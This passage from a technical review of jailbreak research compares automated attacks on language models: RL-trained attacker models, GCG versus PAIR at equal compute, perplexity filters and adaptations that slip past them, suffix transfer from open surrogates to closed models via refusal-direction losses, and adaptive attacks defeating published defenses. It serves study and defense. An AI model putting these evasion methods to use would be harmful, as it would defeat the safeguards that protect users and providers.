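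A control experiment used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a random subset of the requests. Only 4 of 900 replies (0.4%) got the highest score, compared with 2.3% to 7.9% in the main experiment, depending on the topic. The difference is clear but far smaller than a comparison with 97% would suggest.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to the attack, but their results suggest it isn't enough if the model can't keep to its role. Qwen3 235B, one of the four reasoning models, got the highest score on just 12.9% of requests, and its average harm score was lower than the control's. It often revealed its tactics to the target or lost track of whether it was the attacker or the target.

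Newer commercial models are still vulnerable to attacks that rewrite refused prompts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak only if four of five judge models agreed. By that standard, Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful replies, Fable 5 gave 620 and Fable 5.1 gave 1,282. Almost all of these replies came from attacks in which an attacker model rewrote its prompt after refusals, and most came within the first two rewrites.

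### Training the attacker

Some attacks use gradients only to update the attacker model's own weights. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes prompts and is trained to write more like the ones that work on the target. This requires only the target's replies.

In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), this training raised an attacker's success rate on very difficult, unseen tasks from 1.7% to 67.0% per attempt, and from 15.0% to 80.4% with ten attempts per task. If every task were equally hard, ten attempts at 1.7% would succeed about 16% of the time, close to the untrained attacker's result. At 67%, at least one of ten attempts would almost always succeed, so the trained attacker, which reached only 80.4%, must have solved most tasks easily and others hardly ever.

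*Red-TTT* (2026) applies this training during the attack. The attacker model writes a group of prompts for one request, scores the target's replies, and updates its own weights before writing the next group. PAIR records failed prompts only in the attacker's conversation history, whereas Red-TTT uses them to update the attacker's weights. The training aims to raise the best score in a group instead of the average, since an attacker needs only one success.

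OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a varied group of defenders against each other, mostly on prompt injection, using about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. In scenarios unlike those in its training, the attacker found more successful prompt injections than human testers did.

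They also tested whether an attacker does better by refining one attack or by making independent attempts. With the same number of target calls, an ordinary model not trained to attack succeeded more often when it could see the results of earlier attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of calls. He and colleagues saw the opposite trend between TAP and Best-of-N. But in OpenAI's test, the attacker model wrote the independent attempts, whereas Best-of-N makes random character changes, and the task was to override a developer's instructions. The attacker's strength may also matter, since a weak model might stop producing new approaches after a few refusals.

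GPT-Red's testing tool often returned the target's token probabilities as well as its replies, so GPT-Red isn't a purely black-box attacker. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much of its success depended on those probabilities. They describe gradient-based and other automated suffix searches as complementary to GPT-Red.

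## Two comparisons at equal computing cost

He et al. gave every attack the same number of calls to the target model, but that limit would hardly constrain GCG, which needs few calls. Two other studies counted FLOPs for both GCG and gradient-free attacks, and their results differ on whether GCG beats PAIR.

### Counting the operations

For each token it processes, a language model uses each of its parameters about once, in one multiplication and one addition. This gives a standard estimate:

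FLOPs for a forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A forward pass through a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹² FLOPs. A full run of GCG uses 256,000 forward passes, which take about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights of each layer. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the ratio can range from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the network and the batch size. GCG doesn't change the weights, so it could skip about half of this work. Even if it skips nothing, its 500 backward passes add only 0.4% to the total computation. To use much less computation, an attack has to process fewer tokens or use a smaller model.

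We can convert FLOPs into time by assuming a GPU with a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, roughly that of Nvidia's A100. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest assuming that language models reach 30% of the peak during training. At that rate, a full GCG run takes about 76 minutes for one request and more than five days for 100.

### A filter for unnatural text

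GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a provider can try to block them before they reach the model. One way is to measure perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are hard to predict. Perplexity is the geometric mean of 1 divided by each token's probability given the text before it. If every token has a 1 in 100 chance of coming next, the perplexity is 100.

Jain and colleagues tested such a filter in 2023, using a language model to supply the probabilities. It caught essentially every GCG suffix, but a version that checked the prompt in ten-token windows also blocked about 9% of ordinary prompts. They then added perplexity to GCG's loss so that the search would look for suffixes that were both effective and natural, but it couldn't find them. By the time 20% of the attacks got past the windowed filter, the suffixes worked about as well as no suffix.

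In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) calculated perplexity from a table of how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of text, instead of using a language model. Their filter slides an eight-token window along the prompt and blocks the prompt if the perplexity of any window exceeds 38,276. They chose this lenient limit so that 99.9% of windows from ordinary text would pass. If all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary were equally likely to come next, any text would have a perplexity of 32,000, so the filter blocks a prompt only if some window is harder to predict than that.

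The table works less well in some other languages. When the team translated HarmBench requests, the filter blocked 69% of them in Finnish and 29% in German, but none in Chinese.

### Ten models behind the same filter

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on 300 HarmBench requests and ten open models, and judged the results with the HarmBench classifier. They gave every model the same system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling it to behave safely. They tested the attacks without the filter, then with it, and then adapted each attack to get past it. The adapted GCG shortlists only tokens that keep the prompt under the filter's limit. The adapted random search accepts a change only if it lowers the loss and passes the filter, and the adapted PAIR discards rewrites that fail the filter.

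The table gives average success rates in percent. AutoDAN evolves a set of handwritten prompts by recombining and rewording them.

| Attack | Handwritten text supplied | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Template | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | None | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | Starting prompts | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | None | 13 | 13 | 13 |
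| BEAST | None | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The perplexity filter almost completely stopped GCG and random search, but both recovered most of their success once the team adapted them. This contradicts the impression left by Jain and colleagues' failed attempt. The adapted suffixes don't have to be fluent. On Llama 2, random search lowered the median perplexity of its suffixes from about 12 million to 36,000, just under the filter's limit.

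A stricter filter, passing only 95% of ordinary text, would have given more protection. With it, random search succeeded on at most about 25% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but a provider using it would also reject many more harmless prompts.

Boreiko and colleagues also tested a filter that, like Jain's, uses the model's own probabilities. On 50 requests to the same Llama 2, adapted random search succeeded 62% of the time against both this filter and the table-based one, but it took a median of 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs against the model-based filter and 5.2 × 10¹⁶ against the table-based one. They argue that the model-based filter gives a false sense of security, because attacks take more compute to find but succeed just as often. That seems too dismissive if the attacker has limited compute, although a determined attacker would eventually get through.

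Random search's lead over GCG doesn't show that random changes are better than gradient-guided ones, because only random search used a handwritten template. GCG used only the bare request and a 20-token suffix. Random search could also run for up to 100,000 steps, and the team had the judge check its prompts at up to ten points during the run. Running GCG with the same template would have been a much better comparison.

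However, random search without a filter used a median of only 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs on Llama 2, about a twelfth of the estimate for a full GCG run. An attacker with a good template and access to token probabilities evidently doesn't need gradients to break most of these models.

GCG's lead over PAIR is less open to this objection, because neither method had a template. GCG did better on nine of the ten models, but nearly three quarters of its advantage came from Vicuna and the two sizes of Llama 2. The Llama 2 models are unusually resistant to rewritten prompts. On the other seven models, GCG averaged 22% and PAIR 16%.

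The two attacks were also allowed very different amounts of computation. PAIR ran 20 conversations of up to three rounds, using Mixtral, an open model with 47 billion parameters, as both attacker and judge. Even if each call to Mixtral ran to 2,000 tokens, all 60 rounds would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, roughly a twentieth of a full GCG run. GCG could stop early when its loss became low enough, but on difficult requests it could use far more computation than PAIR.

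### The cost of reaching 50%

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, asked how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests. They allowed each attack up to ten steps and stopped at the first success. After each step, the target model replied and the judge evaluated the reply. They counted the computation used by the attack, the replies, the judge and, for PAIR, the attacker model, and averaged it over all requests, including those on which the attack never succeeded.

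The table compares GCG and PAIR on 200 HarmBench requests with an attack that, at each step, randomly picks one of eight handwritten disguises, such as a role-play or an encoded version of the request. Computation is given in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs) and success rates in percent. The table uses the final version of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | GCG, cost to 50% | PAIR, cost to 50% | Templates, cost to 50% | GCG, success in ten steps | PAIR, success in ten steps | Templates, success in ten steps |
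|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 54 | 79 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73 | 97 | 94 |

On Tulu 3, GCG needed seven times as much computation as PAIR and about 20 times as much as the templates. The gaps were similar on JailbreakBench, where GCG needed 494 TFLOPs, PAIR 83 and the templates 27.

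The absolute compute figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Ehghaghi and colleagues say the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, read about 2,000 tokens at a time. By their formula, each verdict would then take 32 TFLOPs, more than the 25.7 they report for the whole template attack on Tulu 3. The ratios are more believable, because with the paper's token counts one GCG step should take about seven times as much compute as one template step, and GCG also needed more steps.

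From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, GCG's compute use rose 20-fold, while the templates' rose only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model much better against GCG than against templates. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so GCG would use about 15 times as much compute even if it needed no more steps. The templates' compute use rose more slowly partly because it includes a judge of fixed size. Their conclusion is better supported by the success rates after ten steps, which fell from 99% to 73% for GCG but only to 94% for the templates.

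Safety training had opposite effects on the two searches. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a version given extra safety training through reinforcement learning. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language, so it didn't prepare the model for the odd strings GCG produces. That might explain why GCG's success rate didn't fall, but it doesn't explain why it rose so much.

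### Why GCG and PAIR change places

The studies differ most obviously in GCG's budget. Boreiko and colleagues gave it a full run. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran it for ten steps and tested only 128 swaps per step, for a total of 1,280 loss evaluations, or half a percent of a full run. GCG changes one token per step, so most of the 20 placeholders in the suffix could still have been in place at the end.

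The ten-step limit can explain why GCG's final success rate was lower, but not why GCG needed more compute to reach 50%. GCG had already passed that mark on Tulu 3 and the three Qwen2.5 models, and running it longer wouldn't have reduced the compute it took to get there. Testing a different number of swaps per step might have, but Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't vary this number. The two studies could both be right if PAIR finds the easy successes with little compute and GCG catches up with a much larger budget. He and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between TAP and Best-of-N as the number of target calls grew.

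Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, using one model from each of the other two studies. They ran GCG for 500 steps and judged 512 of its replies per request. They ran PAIR with its usual 90 prompts and again with 512. The larger version had no rewriting rounds, so it used only the attacker model's first drafts. The table gives success rates in percent on 60 JailbreakBench requests, using the StrongREJECT score with two cut-offs.

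| Model | Score needed | GCG | PAIR, 90 prompts | PAIR, 512 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Above 0.8 | 85 | 60 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Above 0.5 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Llama 3 8B | Above 0.8 | 53 | 19 | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B | Above 0.5 | 87 | 68 | 95 |

With the stricter cut-off, full GCG beat ordinary PAIR on both models. Ehghaghi and colleagues had found PAIR well ahead on the same Qwen model, so the choice of models can't fully explain why the two comparisons disagree. GCG's budget probably matters a lot, and so does PAIR's, since PAIR matched GCG on Qwen when given 512 prompts.

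The ranking also depends on the cut-off. On Llama 3, GCG led the larger PAIR by 12 requests out of 60 at the stricter cut-off but trailed by five at the looser one. A plausible reason is that GCG leaves the request unchanged, so a reply that complies tends to answer it fully, whereas PAIR may get an answer to a milder question.

Drifting off topic is a particular problem in Ehghaghi and colleagues' study, because their judge saw the rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In one example, PAIR began with a request about downloading pirated files without getting caught. After ten rounds, it was asking how to share open-source software, and the judge counted the helpful answer as a successful jailbreak. If about a third of PAIR's successes on Tulu 3 were like this, its true success rate would be about the same as GCG's. Boreiko and colleagues' judge compared each reply with the original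 request, so drifting off topic would not have helped PAIR there.

Automated judges can be unreliable even when they are given the right request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used human labels to check four judges on replies to several attacks, including GCG and PAIR. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with both the attack and the model. However, the test included only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so it contained few plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Boreiko and colleagues labeled a broader sample of 2,000 replies by hand, and the HarmBench classifier matched these labels 92% of the time. It counted 4% of failed attacks as successful and missed 18% of successful ones.

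The system prompts may also have contributed. Boreiko and colleagues used one that stressed safety, while Ehghaghi and colleagues report none. With the safety prompt, PAIR succeeded on 19% of requests to Vicuna and GCG on 70%. In the study that introduced PAIR, the figures were 88% and 56%. This suggests that the safety prompt hinders PAIR more than GCG, although the requests, judges and attacker models also differed. Testing both attacks with and without the prompt would show whether it does.

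PAIR's attacker model is an unlikely explanation. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, much smaller than Mixtral, yet got far higher success rates.

### What FLOPs leave out

A FLOP count depends on which work the researchers include. Limbach and colleagues rank GCG as the least compute-intensive of five attacks, at under 10¹⁴ FLOPs, because they count only the computation done after the suffix is found. Finding the suffix with 512 swaps per step would take thousands of times more. Their estimate for the larger version of PAIR, 9.2 × 10¹⁶, seems much too high, since it counts 75 iterations per prompt when the attack ran only one. Correcting both estimates would give PAIR a much lower FLOP count than GCG.

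The FLOP count excludes human work. Boreiko and colleagues point out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak would take zero FLOPs. Random search and AutoDAN both start from text that somebody had to write and test, and Ehghaghi and colleagues' templates consist almost entirely of such text. Boreiko and colleagues argue that providers are likely to patch against it, which makes it less valuable than its low FLOP count suggests.

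GCG compares more favorably when an attacker reuses a suffix. Optimizing one universal suffix can take a lot of computation, but applying it to each request then takes almost none. Both studies optimized a separate suffix for each request, so they counted GCG's full computation every time.

Attacks that use equal FLOPs can also take very different amounts of time. GCG can test hundreds of suffixes in parallel, while in PAIR one model must write a prompt token by token before another can answer it. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, a run of 200 requests took three to ten GPU-hours with GCG and half an hour to an hour with PAIR or the templates. The GCG run made at most 256,000 loss evaluations, as many as one full attack on a single request, so the estimate of 76 minutes may be too low, though their times also include generating and judging replies. Memory speed and communication between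 chips also affect the time, and Epoch AI included both in the index of AI hardware performance it introduced in November 2026.

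## Suffixes found on open models and tried on closed ones

In both comparisons, GCG used the weights of the model it attacked. Attackers don't have the weights of a closed model such as GPT-4o, but they can run GCG on an open model, called a surrogate, and send the resulting suffix to the closed one. If suffixes transfer reliably, access to the target's gradients adds little over access to the surrogate's.

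### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues tried this on commercial chatbots. They trained two universal suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on both Vicunas and two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They made a fourth by joining the three end to end. The table gives success rates in percent on 388 new requests.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
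|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, the attacker gets four tries, since a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. The best single suffix succeeded on only 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. On PaLM-2, a Google model, the team also sampled eight replies per prompt, so each request had up to 32 chances. But PaLM-2 never complied without a suffix, so the extra chances probably don't explain all of its 66.0% success rate.

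The joined suffix did much better than the shorter ones on GPT-3.5 but worse on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the longer prompt and responded with a request for clarification. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5 and got nearly all of them to work.

### Vicuna as a copy of ChatGPT

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies. Zou and colleagues suggest that this explains the high success rate on GPT-3.5, because attacks on image models transfer much better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between unrelated models. If so, the GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence about other closed models.

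The Claude results fit this explanation less well. Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, although some of that increase could be luck because it was measured with a single suffix. The team also optimized a suffix on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's replies. It had the highest average success rate across a set of closed models, but the average doesn't show whether it worked especially well on Claude, as the explanation predicts. Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter some requests before the model saw them, which may have lowered the success rate.

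Longer optimization could make transfer worse. When the team optimized the suffix on all four surrogates, the suffix's success on closed models rose during the first half of the run, as the loss fell quickly. In the second half, the loss leveled off and transfer declined, probably because the suffix was overfitting to the surrogates. An attacker therefore can't use the surrogates' loss to decide when to stop, but could decide by testing the suffix with a few requests to the target.

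### Failures on other models

Other researchers soon had less success. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) found that suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked much less well on other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran a larger test in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They trained three suffixes on each of three sets of surrogate models from the 2023 experiment and tried them on 13 open models, using Llama Guard as the judge. They counted only how much the suffixes raised the success rate above that of plain requests.

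On Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero, even though the team tested the suffixes on the 25 requests used to train them. These three models had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies, while Vicuna had learned only by imitating example replies. Meade and colleagues found that models trained by imitation were much easier to jailbreak, including with suffixes found on other models, with some exceptions.

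Using preference-trained models as surrogates didn't help. Suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. But this was a poor test of transfer, because GCG often failed on the surrogates themselves. On the larger Llama 2, suffixes optimized on that model raised the success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points.

The team reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI may have patched its models by then, since Zou and colleagues had warned the company before publishing.

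### One good suffix in fifty

Meade and colleagues don't rule out that transferable suffixes exist, and with three suffixes per set of surrogates, they could easily have missed them. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) generated a separate suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open models. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were both universal and transferable. If exactly 10% were, a random sample of three would include none of them 73% of the time.

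The best suffix could be far better than a typical one. On one version of Mistral, transferred suffixes succeeded on 22% of requests when the team tried each one only on the request it was made for, while the best suffix succeeded on 82% of all 50 requests. Transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 remained fairly low, so sample size can't explain all the failures Meade and colleagues found.

Picking the best suffix also requires querying the target. Trying each of 50 suffixes on 50 requests takes 2,500 calls, which a provider could notice. An attacker could get a rough ranking with fewer requests.

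### Pushing the model away from refusal

Researchers have linked transfer to a direction in the model's activations called the refusal direction. They find it by averaging the activations at the end of many harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes a model refuse less, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

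Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models. For every suffix and request, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activations away from refusal and how far it shifted them sideways. For example, if an activation had only two numbers and the refusal direction were (1, 0), a suffix that moved the activation from (4, 1) to (1, 3) would have a push of 3 and a sideways shift of 2.

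The push predicted success better than the sideways shift did on all four models. A push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of a jailbreak by about 21 on Qwen2.5-3B and about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. Similarity in meaning between two requests was only weak evidence that a suffix for one would work on the other.

These figures are for transfer between requests on the same model. Between models, suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak. A larger push again predicted successful transfer from Llama to Qwen, but too few transfers succeeded in the other direction to analyze. When Ball and colleagues added the push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to find better suffixes, the share of suffix and request pairs that produced a jailbreak rose only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

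Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that GCG's universal suffixes work by dominating the information that reaches the last tokens of the chat template, the fixed text a developer puts around each message. Their study concerns transfer between requests. However, templates differ between model families, which might be one reason suffixes transfer poorly between models.

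Huang and colleagues got larger gains from the refusal direction. They minimize

loss = −(1 − β) × log(probability of target reply) + β × (sum of squared refusal components)

where a refusal component is the part of an activation that lies along the refusal direction, measured at the last input token in every layer. The target is the surrogate's own answer once the team has removed the refusal direction from its activations. They tried several values of β, and 0.75 worked best.

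They used this loss with GCG and with AutoDAN, which needs no gradients. Llama 3 was the surrogate in every case. The table gives success rates in percent on 50 held-out AdvBench requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GCG with refusal loss | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 60 | 56 |
| AutoDAN with refusal loss | 90 | 52 | 86 | 76 |

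The refusal loss helped both searches on every target, so the surrogate's internals clearly contain useful information about closed models. AutoDAN beat GCG on all four targets with the refusal loss, so token gradients are apparently not the best way to use that information, though AutoDAN's handwritten starting prompts may explain much of its advantage. The attack also reached 66% on OpenAI's o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model.

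A surrogate's gradients can be more useful than the target's own. On a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, an attack transferred from the undefended model succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests, while ordinary GCG run directly on the defended model succeeded on 2.5%. The two attacks used different losses, so the surrogate isn't solely responsible for the gap. Still, a defense can make the target's loss hard to minimize without removing the weakness that a suffix found on the undefended model exploits.

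*Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) also uses a surrogate model to find transferable prompts without token gradients. It replaces AutoDAN's loss with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts refusal from one layer's activations. With Qwen models as surrogates, probes in the middle layers gave the best transfer, often matching or beating ordinary AutoDAN.

### Making a surrogate resemble its target

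If Vicuna worked because it resembled GPT-3.5, training another surrogate on its target's replies should also improve transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They first compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 20, using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose representations were most similar to it in each model, then divided the number of prompts on both models' lists by the number on at least one.

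They also tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. For the most similar pairs of models, how well a prompt worked on one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. For less similar pairs, it only sometimes was.

They then trained three surrogates on other models' replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included each surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. Training Qwen2.5-14B on replies from Gemma-2-27B raised the two models' similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. For a typical prompt, their two lists went from sharing about 44 of 100 entries to about 59.

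In all three pairs, GCG suffixes optimized on the trained surrogate transferred better than suffixes optimized on the original. This supports the explanation that Zou and colleagues gave for Vicuna. It also means an attacker can improve a surrogate without sending the target any harmful requests. The surrogate's similarity to the target leveled off well before the end of training, so fewer than 52,000 replies might be enough. But training a model on replies from a larger one in the same family barely changed how similar the two were.

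Models with very different designs also seem to represent refusal in similar ways. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) translated the refusal direction of Mamba, a model that doesn't use attention, into Mistral's activations. Removing it gave a 60.0% attack success rate on Mistral, compared with 27.0% for a random direction. This makes transfer between unrelated models more plausible, but the experiment changed the activations directly, which is much easier than finding text with the same effect.

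### Results on newer targets

Better optimizers have improved transfer to old models more than to new ones. Xu and colleagues used TAO-Attack to train a universal suffix on Vicuna, and the suffix succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. TAO-Attack also had higher success rates than GCG and I-GCG on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models, but the rates on those models were low.

Another approach is to require less of the surrogate's reply. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that GCG's loss imposes unnecessary constraints that hurt transfer. In their settings, they compute the loss on only the first two tokens of the target opening, so the suffix does not have to fit the surrogate's exact wording. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) also changes GCG's loss and reports better transfer from Llama 2 and Mistral to Vicuna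 and GPT-3.5, though both targets were already easy for GCG in 2023.

*SlotGCG* (2026) places the optimized tokens at chosen points within the prompt instead of only at the end. It trains the tokens on 50 requests, tests them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports success rates comparable to or higher than those of universal GCG suffixes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, is the newest commercial target in these transfer experiments, so the results don't show how well suffixes work on the leading models of late 2026.

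An attack can also have a high success rate but produce weak replies. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports similar success rates on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79% of requests) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (80%), but the average harmfulness score was 1.74 for Claude and 2.45 for Gemini.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested transfer in their 2026 compute study, using Qwen3-8B in place of a closed model. They describe the surrogate as an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, but their results and tables list Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they almost certainly used. They report that the success rate rose by 0.49 percentage points per TFLOP, so reaching 15% would take about 30 TFLOPs. On the Tulu model, GCG needed 521 TFLOPs to reach 50%.

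The transferred suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests in HarmBench and 6% in JailbreakBench, while GCG succeeded on 99% and 98% on the surrogate. Success on Qwen3-8B rose for the first few steps and then leveled off, which the team attributes to the quality of the suffixes and the target's robustness. But they ran GCG for only ten steps on a very small surrogate, so a longer search on a surrogate more like the target might do better.

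An attacker without the target's gradients can also use handwritten templates. In the same study, these succeeded on 86% of HarmBench requests to the smaller Qwen3-4B, so transferred suffixes look like a poor choice against Qwen3 models.

Prompts written in ordinary language may transfer better. In *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (2024), GPT-4 models refined jailbreak prompts using their own replies. Prompts refined on GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 80% of requests to Claude 3 Opus and 92% of those to Claude 3 Sonnet. The attack used no gradients, and its surrogate was also a closed model.

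### Combining a surrogate with queries

An attacker can also query the target during the search. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a hybrid method in which the attacker optimizes the suffix on a surrogate model and sends the most promising candidates to the target. The attacker uses the target's replies and loss to choose the best candidate, then starts the next step from it. They can fine-tune the surrogate between steps so that it behaves more like the target.

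If the surrogate narrows 512 candidates to 16 at each step, for instance, 500 steps take 8,000 target calls instead of 256,000. A poor surrogate wastes calls on bad candidates, but the attacker can still reject any change that raises the target's loss.

The target has to provide that loss, though. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same requirement for attacks that assume the surrogate and target behave alike. Many commercial interfaces don't return the full loss, and an attacker who can get it could use random search instead. To find out what the surrogate's gradients add, researchers would need to compare the hybrid with random candidates at the same number of target calls.

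Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, use the surrogate only to find a starting point. They search for a suffix that makes the surrogate begin with an agreeable word, then continue with GCG on the target. The two stages together took 500 steps, the same as ordinary GCG. On Llama 2, starting from a Mistral suffix raised the success rate on HarmBench's test requests from 19.5% to 28.9%. Running both stages on Llama 2 raised it to 39.0%. A suffix from another model can evidently save work, but the second stage still requires the target's gradients.

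### When a surrogate is good enough

A surrogate is a fair substitute for the target when it has learned from the target's replies, or when the target is easier to jailbreak than the surrogate. It works best if the attacker can also make many suffixes and test them on the target, since only one has to work. A single untested suffix is unlikely to succeed against a well-defended model from an unrelated family.

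Surrogates are less useful to a developer who wants to know how robust a model is. If transferred suffixes fail, the model may be resistant, or the suffixes may fit the surrogate too closely. Either could explain the 15% on Qwen3-8B. Running the attack on the model itself would help distinguish the two explanations, and GCG needs the model's gradients to do that.

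## Four kinds of attacker against twelve defenses

A developer attacking their own model can use GCG or design an adaptive attack, one aimed at the model's particular defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025; later at USENIX Security 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tested twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks. The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and more than 500 human participants. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although the papers introducing the defenses had mostly reported near-zero attack success.

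### One loop, different signals

The automated attacks all repeat the same loop. They propose candidate texts, score them, select the best, and use those to update how they propose the next ones. They differ in the signal they need from the target.

The gradient attack was GCG as published in 2023, which needs the weights.

In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model without safety training writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score, and revises the prompt over five rounds. The team ran 32 sessions per request and used the best score from each to update the attacker's weights. Against the jailbreak defenses, the score combined the HarmBench classifier's output with the target's perplexity on a harmful reply. Computing perplexity requires the target's token probabilities, so this attack had grey-box access.

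The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite promising prompts, eight at a time, for up to 800 calls to the target. A second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the target's output. The program kept the best prompts of different lengths and levels of word variety so that the search didn't narrow to one early idea. The search needs only the target's outputs, although against the filters the team also gave the attacker the filter's confidence score.

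The human participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it responded to their text, but nobody told them which defense they faced or whether there was one.

### The two jailbreak defenses

Only two of the twelve defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks. One of them, RPO (robust prompt optimization), adds optimized protective text to the prompt. On HarmBench requests, GCG succeeded against it 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%.

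Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. Schwinn and Geisler had already reached 100% with optimized vectors, and the new result shows that attacks using only text can do the same.

These figures may be slightly too high, because an attacker trained on a classifier's outputs can learn to exploit its mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw something similar when attacking StruQ, a prompt-injection defense. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This earned a high score but was not evidence about the defense.

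### The ten prompt-injection defenses

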